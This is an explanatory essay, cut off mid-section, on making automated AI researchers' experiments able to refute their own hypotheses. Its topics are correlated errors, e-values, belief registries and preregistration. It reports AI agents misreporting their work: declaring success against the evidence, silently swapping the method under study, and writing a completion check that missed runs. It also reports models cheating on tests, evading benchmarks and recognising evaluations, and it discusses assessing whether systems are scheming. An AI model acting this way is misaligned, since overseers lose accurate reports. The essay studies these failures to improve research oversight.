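# Designing experiments that can refute an automated researcher's own hypotheses

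## Automated researchers and the errors their experiments can share

An automated researcher is an AI agent that proposes hypotheses or methods, runs experiments and interprets the results with little human direction. Machine learning suits such agents because its experiments happen entirely in software, so an agent can write the training code, train a model and measure it without physical equipment. Several laboratories hope to use these agents for alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend.

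The agent works in a cycle. It reads the literature and its notes on earlier attempts, then forms a hypothesis, such as that a certain kind of training data will make a model less prone to flattery. It designs an experiment, writes and runs the code, compares the trained model's score with the untrained model's, and writes down a conclusion, which shapes the next hypothesis. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which five agents repeat this cycle in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading one another's results.

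In a human research group, several people usually share the work of forming a hypothesis, designing the experiment and interpreting the result, and any of them may object. With an automated researcher, one model may do all three, so a mistaken assumption it starts from can affect every stage. A laboratory that runs fifty copies of the agent may then repeat the same mistake fifty times. The practical problem is to design experiments whose results would contradict the hypothesis if it were false, even when the researcher has not noticed how it could be false.

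### An honesty score that goes up

Take a hypothetical case. A laboratory asks an automated researcher for a training method that makes a chat model more honest. The researcher measures honesty with a benchmark of 100 prompts, each of which presses the model to assert something false. A scoring program compares each reply with what the same model says when someone asks it neutrally. If the two conflict, the reply is a lie, and the honesty score is the percentage of replies that are not lies. The researcher tries a method, the score climbs from 60 to 85, and it concludes that the model has become more honest. These are the (invented) replies behind the scores:

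| Replies to 100 prompts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answers | 45 | 45 |
| Evasions | 15 | 40 |
| Lies | 40 | 15 |
| Honesty score | 60 | 85 |

The model gives the same number of honest answers as before. It has learned to respond that the matter is complicated or that it would rather not comment, and the scoring rule gives those responses full credit.

Real benchmarks have this property, and the people who build them generally know it. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) counts a model that answers "No comment" to every question as perfectly truthful, so it scores informativeness separately. The best model tested gave true answers to 58% of questions, but answers that were both true and informative to only 21%. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) tests a way of making a model more truthful by altering its internal activity. In one of its sample outputs,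 the unaltered model claims to have stopped believing the Earth is flat after seeing it from space. The altered model replies that it has no comment, which counts as more truthful but is uninformative.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest real counterpart to the example, a benchmark built to separate honesty from factual accuracy. It elicits a model's belief with neutral questions, applies pressure, and checks whether the model's statement under pressure contradicts that belief. The honesty score is one minus the probability of a lie, and evasions do not count as lies. This choice is defensible, since the paper set out to measure explicit falsehoods and reports evasions separately, but the honesty score alone can mislead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest lying rate of the ten models listed, 26.6%, so its honesty score is about 73. No model shown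 was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, so at least 27% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results were neither honest answers nor lies.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also reports low agreement between MASK's labels and an AI judge that read the full transcripts. The judge frequently found lies in transcripts that MASK labels honest, and when the researchers checked by hand, they often agreed with the judge. They consider this less of a problem when the benchmark is used only to compare models' overall tendencies, so it matters more for work that relies on individual labels.

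A careful researcher can anticipate the evasion problem. One human-written proposal that Chen and colleagues reprint includes a check on hedging, because "a model that stops expressing beliefs would look safer while being less honest".

### Noise, implementation errors and conceptual errors

A wrong conclusion can come from chance, from the code or from the idea, and each calls for a different remedy.

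Noise is variation due to chance, such as which prompts were in the test or which random seed started the training. A score of 60 percent on 100 prompts has a standard error of about five points, so a three-point rise would be weak evidence of improvement, while a 25-point rise is unlikely to be luck. More data reduces noise at a known rate (a hundred times as many prompts cut the standard error to a tenth), and repeating a run helps show whether its result was lucky.

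An implementation error is a mismatch between the plan and the code. For example, the scoring script might load the wrong model's answers or record a crashed reply as an honest one. Rerunning the script repeats the error. Someone can find it by checking the code against the plan, or by writing a new program from the plan and getting a different number.

A conceptual error is a wrong assumption about what the experiment studies or measures. In the honesty example, the code may be correct. The rise in the score is real and appears again with new seeds, and a reviewer who compares the code with the plan finds no mistake, but the conclusion is still false. To find the error, someone has to compare the plan with what it is supposed to measure, here by reading the replies.

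The same symptom can come from either of the last two kinds of error. If the plan had specified that evasions earn no credit and the script had credited them anyway, the error would be in the implementation, and a code review would probably catch it. So a reviewer has to find out what the plan specified before deciding which check failed.

### How much a passed test is worth

The damage that a conceptual error does to an experiment can be put as a number. Define the strength of a test as

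strength = P(pass if the hypothesis is true) / P(pass if the hypothesis is false)

Statisticians call the strength of a test its likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds in favour of the hypothesis by this ratio. In the honesty example, the hypothesis is that the method makes the model more honest, and a pass is a rise in the score too large for noise to explain.

Suppose the researcher initially gives the hypothesis a 50% probability, which is odds of 1 to 1. If the test passes with probability 0.9 when the hypothesis is true and 0.1 when it is false, its strength is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. A pass moves the odds to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

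If the benchmark rewards evasion, the many training methods that make a model more guarded without making it more honest will also pass. Suppose this raises the second probability from 0.1 to 0.8. The strength then drops to 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and a pass raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to only 53%. But a pass looks the same whether or not the benchmark rewards evasion, so a researcher who has not thought of evasion will still put the second probability at 0.1 and report 90%.

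It is tempting to run the experiment again. If ten passes were ten independent tests of strength 9, the odds would come to 9 multiplied by itself ten times, about 3.5 billion to 1. The repeats here share an error, though, and that changes the sum. One way to get the figure of 0.8 is this: when the method fails to improve honesty, there is a 7/8 chance that it teaches evasion, which passes as often as real honesty does (0.9), and a 1/8 chance that it teaches neither, in which case it passes with probability 0.1. Whichever holds, it holds in all ten repeats. The probability of ten passes is then

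- if the hypothesis is true: 0.9^10 ≈ 0.349
- if it is false: 7/8 × 0.9^10 + 1/8 × 0.1^10 ≈ 0.305

The ratio is 8/7, or about 1.14, which puts the probability of the hypothesis at 53.3%, up from 52.9% after one run. A thousand repeats would do no better, because repetition shows only that the method affects the score, not whether the effect comes from honesty or evasion. Even with the correct strength of 1.125 for each run, multiplying ten of them together gives a mistaken 76%, because it treats the flaw as arising independently in each run.

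By contrast, in a single run on a different benchmark that gives credit only for direct, honest answers, the model would pass with probability 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false, whether or not it has turned evasive. A pass would raise the probability of the hypothesis from 53% to 91%, and a fail would lower it to 11%. This is a discriminating experiment, one whose likely result depends on which of the rival hypotheses is true.

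The figures are assumptions, and in real work nobody knows the second probability. Estimating it means listing the ways a false hypothesis could still pass, and the researcher in the example fell short at that step.

### Why automation may make shared errors worse

Human scientists share assumptions too, but *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automation makes the problem worse. The paper, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that studies risks from advanced AI, describes a hypothetical programme in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to show that the next generation is safe. This research feeds into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new system is not scheming, meaning that it is not strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Even assuming that the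 agents doing the research are not scheming either, the programme can produce a confident, well-documented assessment that is wrong.

Their argument depends on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criterion of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Writing the code for an honesty benchmark is mostly a crisp task, but deciding how much the benchmark reveals about honesty is fuzzy. Alignment research involves many such decisions because researchers can rarely measure the property they care about.

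On these tasks, Bowkis and colleagues expect an agent's errors to be harder to see than a person's. Training on human approval removes the errors that human judges notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file scheming_test.py and so reveal the test to the model it is testing. Reviewers who have many papers to check will also hurry, and some future arguments may rest on concepts that people cannot follow.

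They also expect the errors to be more correlated, meaning that several researchers, models or experiments tend to make them together, so agreement is weak evidence. Agents share weights, training data and the biases of the reward signal that trained them. Human reviewers share blind spots, and papers reuse methods and assumptions from earlier papers. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new system is not scheming. Together, the papers make scheming look unlikely if they are treated as independent. But if all ten assume the same theory of why models behave as they do, and that theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten fails. Each paper may be correct within its stated uncertainty, and the mistake is to combine them as if they were independent. The arithmetic is the same as for the ten honesty runs.

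Checking the papers in pairs for common assumptions would not be enough, because a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them do. For example, the result of one fair coin toss, the result of a second, and whether the two match are independent in pairs, but any two of them determine the third. Asking an agent to pick out the few most important papers simplifies the calculation but requires trusting the agent's choice. The problem gets worse once agents write their own metrics, because a flaw in a metric carries over into all the work that optimises against it.

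Science normally corrects such errors by iteration. Physicists accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues agree, but note that iteration works less well where hypotheses are hard to verify, as in psychology. They doubt that alignment can rely on it, because an over-optimistic assessment could put a misaligned system into use before anyone finds the mistake. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note from the institute's alignment team, attributes the difficulty to a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Testing a treatment in patients gives direct feedback but may kill someone, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may give misleading results. Capabilities research has intermediate options,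 such as letting a model trade with a virtual wallet before a real one, but there may be none for aligning a superintelligent system.

The honesty example shows a more mundane way for iteration to fail. If the researcher hill-climbs, repeatedly changing the method and keeping whatever raises the score, each round selects for better evasion. In this case, users would eventually complain about a model that never answers. The worry is about errors that no such complaint reveals in time.

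Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect automated researchers' errors to be more correlated than those of human scientists, but do not estimate how much more. The figures they cite on current models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks, concern cutting corners under pressure. These figures are weak evidence of how often an agent sincerely misunderstands its own benchmark, which is a different problem.

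### The case that the problem is tractable

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is more hopeful. In a 2023 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he argued that many tasks, including alignment research, are easier to evaluate than to do, and that researchers could iterate on the problem. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, adds that much of the field now has measurable targets. Automated audits, in which one AI agent tries to provoke misbehaviour and another model judges the transcript, track the alignment of production models. Automated attacks on safeguards measure progress on controlling untrusted models. In other areas, people can write a scoring rubric, let the agents optimise for it, and refine it when a loophole appears. He also thinks it is enough to build a trustworthy automated researcher of about human ability, whose work human experts can still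 read, rather than align a superintelligence directly. Where such agents lack judgement, they can try many things, filter the findings and replicate the most interesting ones many times.

Of these proposals, replication is the weakest answer to Bowkis and colleagues. It addresses noise, and it also addresses implementation errors if the second agent writes its own code. But unless the replications differ in design, they will repeat a shared conceptual error, as the ten honesty runs did. Measurability alone doesn't protect against such an error either, since the honesty score was measurable.

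Readable work is a better answer, because anyone who read twenty of the evasive replies would see what had happened and could correct the benchmark the same afternoon. Leike also gives an example of experimental feedback working. Anthropic's models scored as markedly less misaligned over six months of 2025, and a possible explanation other than real improvement was that they had learned to recognise tests and behave well in them. The company found a training dataset that made Claude Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested, and removed it. If test awareness had explained the good scores, removing the dataset should have made them worse, but the final model was both less aware of being tested and less misaligned.

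How much this helps depends on how long people remain able to read the work and whether they take the time to do so. Leike concedes that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025 despite much effort. Once models act in ways people no longer understand, he expects the work to resemble hill-climbing on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust.

Until then, a laboratory can arrange its experiments so that shared errors are more likely to show. It can instruct the researcher to try to refute its own hypothesis, which in the honesty example means asking what else would raise the score. Preregistration, which records the hypothesis, predictions and analysis in unalterable form before anyone sees the results, keeps the researcher from later redefining honesty to include evasion. A human or another model family (models from one developer that share architecture, training data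 or training methods) can specify the experiment, which helps to the extent that their mistakes differ from the researcher's, a difference the laboratory can measure. In an adversarial collaboration, two advocates, one arguing that the model became more honest and the other that it became more evasive, design one experiment together and agree beforehand what each outcome would mean. A held-out task, a test kept from the researcher until its work is done and used only on the final result, shows whether the gain also appears outside the original benchmark. Finally, a laboratory can combine these checks on a single project and plant errors in it, along the lines Bowkis and colleagues propose, to count how many the checks catch.

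## Making the researcher test against its own hypothesis

The easiest check is to tell the researcher to look for evidence against its own hypothesis. How much this adds depends on what agents do without that instruction.

### What agents do by default

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) collected more than 25,000 runs of AI agents on tasks from eight scientific domains. Some tasks required the agent to carry out a known procedure, such as a molecular simulation, while others required it to work out something hidden, such as which ions a solution contained. The agents used three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B), each in two scaffolds. A scaffold is the program that writes a model's prompts, runs the tools it calls and returns the results.

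To study the agents' reasoning, the team had a model label each step of a log as a hypothesis, a test, evidence and so on, and mark which steps drew on which others. In 68% of runs, the agent obtained a result but did not use it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. In 26%, it revised a belief because evidence contradicted it, and in 7%, it used several independent tests to check one hypothesis.

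There are several reasons not to rely on the exact figures. They are percentages of runs, so the 74% without such a revision includes any runs in which nothing contradicted the agent. Agents ignored evidence most often in procedural tasks (82%), where a stray result may not matter much, and less often in tasks that called for hypotheses (60%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling and was also one of the three models studied. All three models are also old by now. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025.

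*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to take a machine learning idea from proposal to finished paper with little human help, using 2025 models. Three of them failed. The agents declared success when the results plainly showed failure, partly because the agent that evaluated each experiment read the coding agent's summaries instead of the raw logs. They ran one project with a single random seed. They also kept testing a hypothesis even though their baseline, the standard method used for comparison, performed 95% below its established level, which made any comparison meaningless. In a project on planning, training took too long, so the coding agent replaced the method under study with a simpler one, and the experiment no longer tested the hypothesis.

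Newer models still check themselves leniently. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave nine agents 15 research directions that scientists had proposed as follow-ups to existing papers, usually their own. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the scientists' conditions. The team read the logs behind 64 submissions and found that in 58, the agent treated a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. In 34, the agent noticed a shortfall but only wrote it down, or settled for a weaker solution, instead of fixing it.

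In one case, an agent running Claude Fable 5 planned to test four kinds of mathematical function at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to confirm that every run had finished. Because that program took its list of runs from the launch script, it could not detect the four planned runs that the script had left out, and it reported 41 of 41 runs complete.

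These agents had already received a request to review their work. Whenever one stopped, Lee and colleagues restarted it, up to five times, and had it assess whether its submission was complete. A general request of this kind plainly does not prevent lenient checking, though without a comparison group nobody can say how much it reduced it. It is also unclear how well the 64 logs represent the two strongest models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The paper gives the pool as 105 submissions, which is what seven agents would have produced, yet describes the sample as covering all nine. GPT-6 Astra did pass a separate check for fabricated or unverifiable claims on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents passed on none. (GPT-6 Astra was also the grader.)

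### An instruction to look for counterexamples

A more specific instruction may work better than a request for review. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two such instructions on a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 obeyed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. After each triple, he told them whether it obeyed the rule. The rule was that the numbers increase. Only six got it right the first time they announced an answer.

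The difficulty is easiest to see with a particular guess. Suppose someone guesses that each number is two more than the last. This table gives the answer that the guess and two rival rules predict for four possible tests:

| Proposed triple | Guess: each number is two more than the last | Rival: any increasing numbers | Rival: even numbers, each two more than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-12-14 | yes | yes | yes |
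| 1-2-3 | no | yes | no |
| 6-4-2 | no | no | no |
| 1-3-5 | yes | yes | no |

In Wason's 2-4-6 task, someone who guesses that the numbers must go up by two and keeps proposing triples like 10-12-14 will keep hearing yes, even though the actual rule is any three increasing numbers. People whose first answer was right had proposed 1.79 triples that didn't fit their current guess for every one that did, compared with 0.24 for the others.

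Jhaveri and colleagues turned this into a game for language models, with various hidden rules. Each game started from a triple that satisfied the hidden rule and three others. On each of 45 turns, the model stated a guess, proposed a triple and learned whether the triple obeyed the hidden rule. With no special instruction, every model proposed more triples that fit its guess than triples that didn't, and success rates ranged from 6% to 73% of games.

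The first instruction, Think-in-Opposites, tells the model to pick one property of its previous triple and build a new triple with the opposite property. After 2-4-6, it might try odd numbers or a decreasing sequence. The second, Dual-Goal, tells the model to find two rules, DAX and MED. DAX is the original hidden rule, and MED covers every triple that breaks it. The feedback is then "DAX" or "MED" instead of yes or no, so a triple that breaks the guessed rule becomes an example of something the model is looking for.

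The paper's headline result is that such instructions raised average success from 42% to 56%. That average covers only the models with a thinking mode, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Averaging the results that Jhaveri and colleagues list for each model gives a more mixed picture:

| Average success | No instruction | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models with thinking | 42% | 55% | 57% |
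| Five models without thinking | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| All eleven | 32% | 41% | 37% |

Three models count twice because the team ran them with thinking on and off. Dual-Goal lowered success for three of the five models without thinking, and Qwen3-32B fell from 33% to 10%. Think-in-Opposites did not lower success for any model, so it is the safer of the two. Most automated researchers run on models that reason before answering, so the first row applies to them, but a laboratory can easily try an instruction on its own model first.

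It is less certain that the gain comes from more attempts at refutation. With Think-in-Opposites, Qwen3-32B in thinking mode went from 0.14 incompatible tests per compatible one to 0.54, and its success rate rose from 41% to 61%. But the same instruction raised QwQ-32B's success rate from 50% to 59% while its ratio of incompatible to compatible tests hardly changed (0.36 to 0.37). Some models also wrote much more per turn when instructed, so extra reasoning may account for part of the improvement.

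The ratio is a crude measure. In the first table, 6-4-2 is an incompatible test, but all three rules predict the same answer, so the result can't distinguish between them. The test that distinguishes the guess from "any increasing numbers" is 1-2-3.

A compatible test can also refute a hypothesis. Klayman and Ha made this objection to Wason in 1987, as Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge. If the true rule is narrower than the guess, a triple that fits the guess can still get the answer no. In the table, 1-3-5 fits the guess, and a no would show that the guess is too broad. Wason's rule and most of the rules in the new experiment are very broad, which favours incompatible tests. In research, the better test depends on how the hypothesis is likely to be wrong. If a researcher claims that a training method works on all models, the natural way to refute the claim is to try the method on another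 model, which is a compatible test.

The honesty example needs an incompatible test because evasion can also raise the score, which makes the truth broader than the researcher's guess. Trying more datasets of honest answers would be like proposing 10-12-14. Thinking in opposites might lead the researcher to train a model on evasive answers instead. If that also raised the score, the benchmark would be flawed.

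This works only if the researcher picks evasiveness as the property to reverse. If it reversed the answers' length or topic instead, it would learn nothing. The game is also easier than research because its feedback is always correct, while the researcher's feedback comes from the benchmark that contains the mistake. The gain of 13 or 14 points is therefore evidence that models search better when told to look for counterexamples, but weaker evidence that they will notice a conceptual error in their own work.

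A laboratory can make the instruction more useful by asking the researcher to name a rival explanation before each experiment. The rival should also be able to produce the result the researcher hopes for, and the researcher should choose a test on which the two explanations predict different results. Someone reviewing the logs can then check whether the predictions differed. If they match, the test deserves no credit, however hard the researcher says it tried to refute itself. If the researcher cannot think of a serious rival, somebody else has to argue for one, as in adversarial collaboration.

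### POPPER and the running total of evidence

An instruction does not settle how many tests to run or when the evidence is sufficient. POPPER, a system that Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, has a rule for both. They named it after Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that experiments can refute a hypothesis but never prove it. It works in rounds:

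1. A design agent derives a testable implication of the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein, one implication is that ZAP70's activity correlates with that of related genes across tissues. The agent also states the null hypothesis for this test, that no such correlation exists.
2. A relevance checker, which is also a language model, judges how closely the test bears on the main hypothesis and rejects it if the link is weak.
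3. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis. It returns a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true.
4. The system converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it into a running total.
5. It stops when the total reaches 1/α, where α is the highest false-positive rate the user will accept, or when it has used up its allowance of tests.

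The design agent sees the datasets' names and descriptions but not the data, so it cannot pick an analysis after seeing that the result is favourable.

E-values let an agent keep testing a hypothesis while limiting its overall risk of a false positive. Without such a correction, an agent that runs up to five independent tests of a true null hypothesis, each with a 5% false-positive rate, and stops at the first success will wrongly reject it 23% of the time. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. It resembles the payoff of a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis at fair odds, and multiplying e-values resembles staking all the winnings on the next bet. If the null hypothesis is true, the bettor cannot expect to make money, whatever bets they choose and whenever they stop. The probability of ever turning one dollar into 20 is then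 at most 1/20.

Huang and colleagues convert p-values with the formula

e = κ × p^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1

and their published example fits κ = 1/2, which gives e = 1/(2√p). When the null hypothesis is true, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of 1/(2√p) over that range is exactly 1, as the definition requires. Here is an invented run with α = 0.05, so that the threshold is 20:

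| Test | p-value | e-value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 0.0625 | 2 | 25 |

The total passes 20 after the third test, and the system stops. That test would have missed the conventional 0.05 cut-off on its own, but it still adds evidence. A p-value above 0.25 gives an e-value below 1 and lowers the total, so a disappointing test counts against the hypothesis. The trade-off for this flexibility is a stricter standard for single results, since one test alone would need a p-value of 0.000625 to reach 20.

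In the team's ZAP70 example, the first test gave p = 1.0 and cut the total to 0.5. The second gave p = 0.0088 and raised it to 2.67. The third produced no result, and the fourth gave p = 0.00047, for a final total of 30.78. This is half what the three completed tests should give, so the failed analysis seems to have counted as a p-value of 1. The team had set α to 0.1, which puts the threshold at 10, so the hypothesis passed.

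Despite its name, POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis (that the researcher's hypothesis is false), not the researcher's hypothesis itself. If the combined evidence from its tests reaches the threshold, POPPER declares the researcher's hypothesis validated. Otherwise, the hypothesis is left unvalidated but not refuted. This is ordinary significance testing with a sound rule for combining results, and a researcher that aims to be right still aims for every test to reject the null hypothesis.

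POPPER guards well against chance findings. Huang and colleagues tested it on one collection of hypotheses from published research in six fields and two collections about the genes that regulate immune proteins. They made false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of the data. With α at 0.1, POPPER wrongly validated 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5% of the false hypotheses in the three collections. Its power, the share of true hypotheses it validated, was 64%, 58% and 59%. When the researchers combined the p-values by an older standard method, the false-positive rate rose to between 17% and 31%.

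Nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians who had or were pursuing doctorates also tested the interleukin-2 hypotheses. Their error rate and power were close to POPPER's, although with nine people only a large difference would have shown up. POPPER was 9.7 times faster and ran about 2.5 times as many tests.

The guarantee does not cover a wrong step from the hypothesis to its implication. The proof assumes that whenever the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every derived test is also true. In the honesty example, the main null is that the training method doesn't make the model more honest, and the researcher might derive from it that the score will not rise. A standard test comparing 60 honest scores out of 100 with 85 out of 100 gives a p-value of about 0.000075 and an e-value of about 58, so POPPER would stop after one test and validate the hypothesis. But the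 score rose because of evasion, so the derived null is false even though the main null is true. More tests on the same benchmark would only increase the combined e-value.

The relevance checker is the main defence against this. Without it, the false-positive rate on the two immune collections rose from about 8% to 34% and 30%. Three authors rated 90 proposed tests by the checker's own criteria and considered 77% of them strongly implied by the hypothesis. The checker passed 85%, so it is somewhat too lenient. The team also sorted 128 failed runs by cause, mostly with the help of a model. Most of the failures they could explain were in the ideas and not in the implementation. In 36% of the runs the agent had misread what a p-value meant in context, in 28% it had designed an ineffective test, and in 17% the hypothesis did not imply the test. Incorrect test code accounted for 9%.

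The measured error rates probably understate the danger for alignment research. Shuffling the columns destroys the relationships between them, so these experiments contained few effects that could make a false hypothesis look true. Evasion can make one look true because it is a real effect of the training. The proof also assumes that the model's training was independent of the data, which is hard to ensure with public datasets that its training text may have discussed.

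A laboratory that runs many researchers is also more likely to validate a false hypothesis. If 50 copies each test one at α = 0.05, two or three will validate it by chance. Huang and colleagues point out that dividing α by the number of hypotheses controls this, but here it raises the threshold from 20 to 1,000.

### Writing beliefs down

POPPER tests one hypothesis until it reaches a verdict. Other systems make an agent record what it believes and why, to try to keep it from forgetting or ignoring evidence over a whole investigation.

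*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) introduces the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which gives an agent a registry of hypotheses. Each hypothesis starts with a probability and a written reason. The agent can change the probability only by attaching evidence, and if the evidence comes from a computation or analysis, the agent must first certify that the result is trustworthy. It can mark a hypothesis as supported at a probability of 0.8 or above and as refuted at 0.2 or below. The registry keeps every entry permanently, so a person can trace each verdict to the evidence behind it.

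On three questions about crystal structures, an agent using GPT-5.5 both raised and lowered its confidence in hypotheses. For example, it lowered the probability it gave one textbook explanation for how atoms arrange themselves from 0.50 to 0.14. An agent with the same model and computing tools but a conventional planning scaffold spent 83% of its research steps on tests and recorded no updates to its beliefs. However, only the first agent had a tool for recording updates, which partly accounts for the difference. Takahara and Mizoguchi do not compare the accuracy of the two agents' conclusions.

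The protocol is limited in what it can do about conceptual errors, for two reasons. The agent certifies its own evidence, so it can certify a flawed benchmark. Also, every hypothesis that started above 0.7 in these runs ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi note that either the agent's confidence was justified or it never tested its favourite ideas severely enough. The second possibility matters if an agent is confidently wrong.

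In November, *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presented a similar system, EpiCompass, and did measure accuracy. The agent proposes a formula for a hidden scientific law. The system tests every proposed formula against every experiment so far and labels each result as supporting, conflicting or neutral. The model then uses these labels to assign a probability to each hypothesis. When it needs a new hypothesis, it drafts four and selects one. It has to review the whole record before submitting an answer.

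The comparison included a plain agent and a simplified version of POPPER that reports whether each test passed or failed, without e-values. The figures are the percentage of laws each agent identified correctly:

| Benchmark | Model | Plain agent | Simplified POPPER | EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewtonBench (altered physical laws) | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.6 | 53.7 | 60.9 |
| | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.7 | 44.2 | 53.0 |
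| | Muse Glimmer 30B | 66.5 | 66.5 | 72.1 |
| ActiveSciBench-Chem (enzyme reactions) | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 64.2 | 75.3 | 79.0 |
| | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87.7 | 70.4 | 90.1 |
| | Muse Glimmer 30B | 69.1 | 67.9 | 85.2 |

EpiCompass beat the plain agent every time, while the falsification tests sometimes helped and once did serious harm. Badly designed tests may have led the agent to abandon correct answers. On NewtonBench with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the plain agent recognised conflicting evidence but kept its belief in 15.7% of runs, compared with 9.5% for the agent with EpiCompass.

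Recording beliefs was only part of the reason. Yu and colleagues removed the components one after another, again with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On the chemistry benchmark, belief updates made the largest difference, 11 points. On NewtonBench, they added about 3 points, while drafting several hypotheses and choosing among them added about 7.

These benchmarks also suit the method unusually well, because a program can check a formula against old data. An automated alignment researcher would have to judge for itself whether a result conflicts with a hypothesis such as "the model has become more honest", since no program can check that the same way. A better fit also does not guarantee better understanding. On a third benchmark, about the motion of particles in imaginary worlds, EpiCompass with Gemini 3.7 Flash cut the agent's prediction error tenfold, but the score for its written explanations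 fell slightly, from 0.539 to 0.506.

### Scaffolds against models

These gains seem to contradict Ríos-García and colleagues, who concluded that better scaffolds alone cannot fix how agents reason. In their statistical model of task success, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance and scaffold choice for 1.5%.

The 1.5% figure comes from comparing only two general-purpose scaffolds, one that alternates reasoning with actions and one built around structured tool calls. The small difference between them leaves open what effect a scaffold designed for refutation might have.

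An instruction can also explain a small share of the variance and still produce a useful gain. When the six thinking models played the number game with no instruction and with Think-in-Opposites, the choice of model accounted for about 83% of the variation in the twelve success rates and the instruction for about 15%, because the models differ so much. The instruction still raised average success by 12 points, and it takes almost no effort to add.

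Ríos-García and colleagues ran another experiment that is harder to dismiss, in which they inserted steps from earlier successful runs into an agent's history before it started. In procedural tasks such as building a machine-learning predictor, one or two good steps were enough to improve the result. In tasks such as identifying a molecule from its spectra, the agent improved only when it received nearly the whole solution. If an agent can't build on a partly completed correct investigation, advice on how to investigate may not help it much either.

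How well the methods in this section work also depends on the model. Dual-Goal helped every model with thinking and hurt most of those without it. POPPER kept its error rate near the limit with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku it validated 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses. In one of three runs with GPT-4.1, Takahara and Mizoguchi's agent proposed three hypotheses and ran computations but never attached a result to any of the hypotheses. A laboratory therefore has to retest a procedure whenever it changes the model.

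A model can also learn this habit through training. Jhaveri and colleagues recorded the tests that models proposed when given the Think-in-Opposites instruction, covering 72,000 turns from 1,600 games. They then trained models to propose the same tests without the instruction. The trained models did about as well as models that received the instruction. A small model almost tripled its success rate after training on games that a larger model had played with the instruction.

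Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. The trained models got better at working out which objects switch on a machine, though not as much as when they received an instruction written for that task. With up to five retries after a wrong answer, the smaller model solved 60% of the problems from a mathematics competition, up from 33%, while the larger model's gain was too small to distinguish from chance. But in the mathematics test, the model was told that its answer was wrong. An automated researcher with a flawed benchmark sees a rising score instead, and has to suspect the flaw without being told.

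## Fixing predictions and analysis before the results are seen

Even a researcher that tries to refute its own hypothesis can decide what counts as a refutation after seeing the result. Suppose the honesty score in the running example had risen only from 60 to 63. The researcher could leave out the prompts on which the model did worst, switch to another scoring program, or say that it had expected an improvement only on questions about politics. Any of these choices might be reasonable, but a reader of the final report could not tell that the researcher made it because the first result was disappointing. Preregistration requires the researcher to fix the prompts, the scoring program and the prediction before it sees any results.

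### Opposite conclusions from one dataset

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same data from an American health survey and opposite goals. Agent A had to produce an analysis consistent with the hypothesis that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, scored from 0 to 27. Agent B had to produce an analysis that found no association. Both ran on GPT-5.2-Codex and could make only analytic choices that an epidemiologist could defend.

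| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in depression score per 10 nmol/L of vitamin D | −0.045 | +0.005 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.068 to −0.023 | −0.05 to +0.06 |
| p-value | 0.0006 | 0.855 |

(Agent B reported its estimate per 1 nmol/L, so the table multiplies it by ten.)

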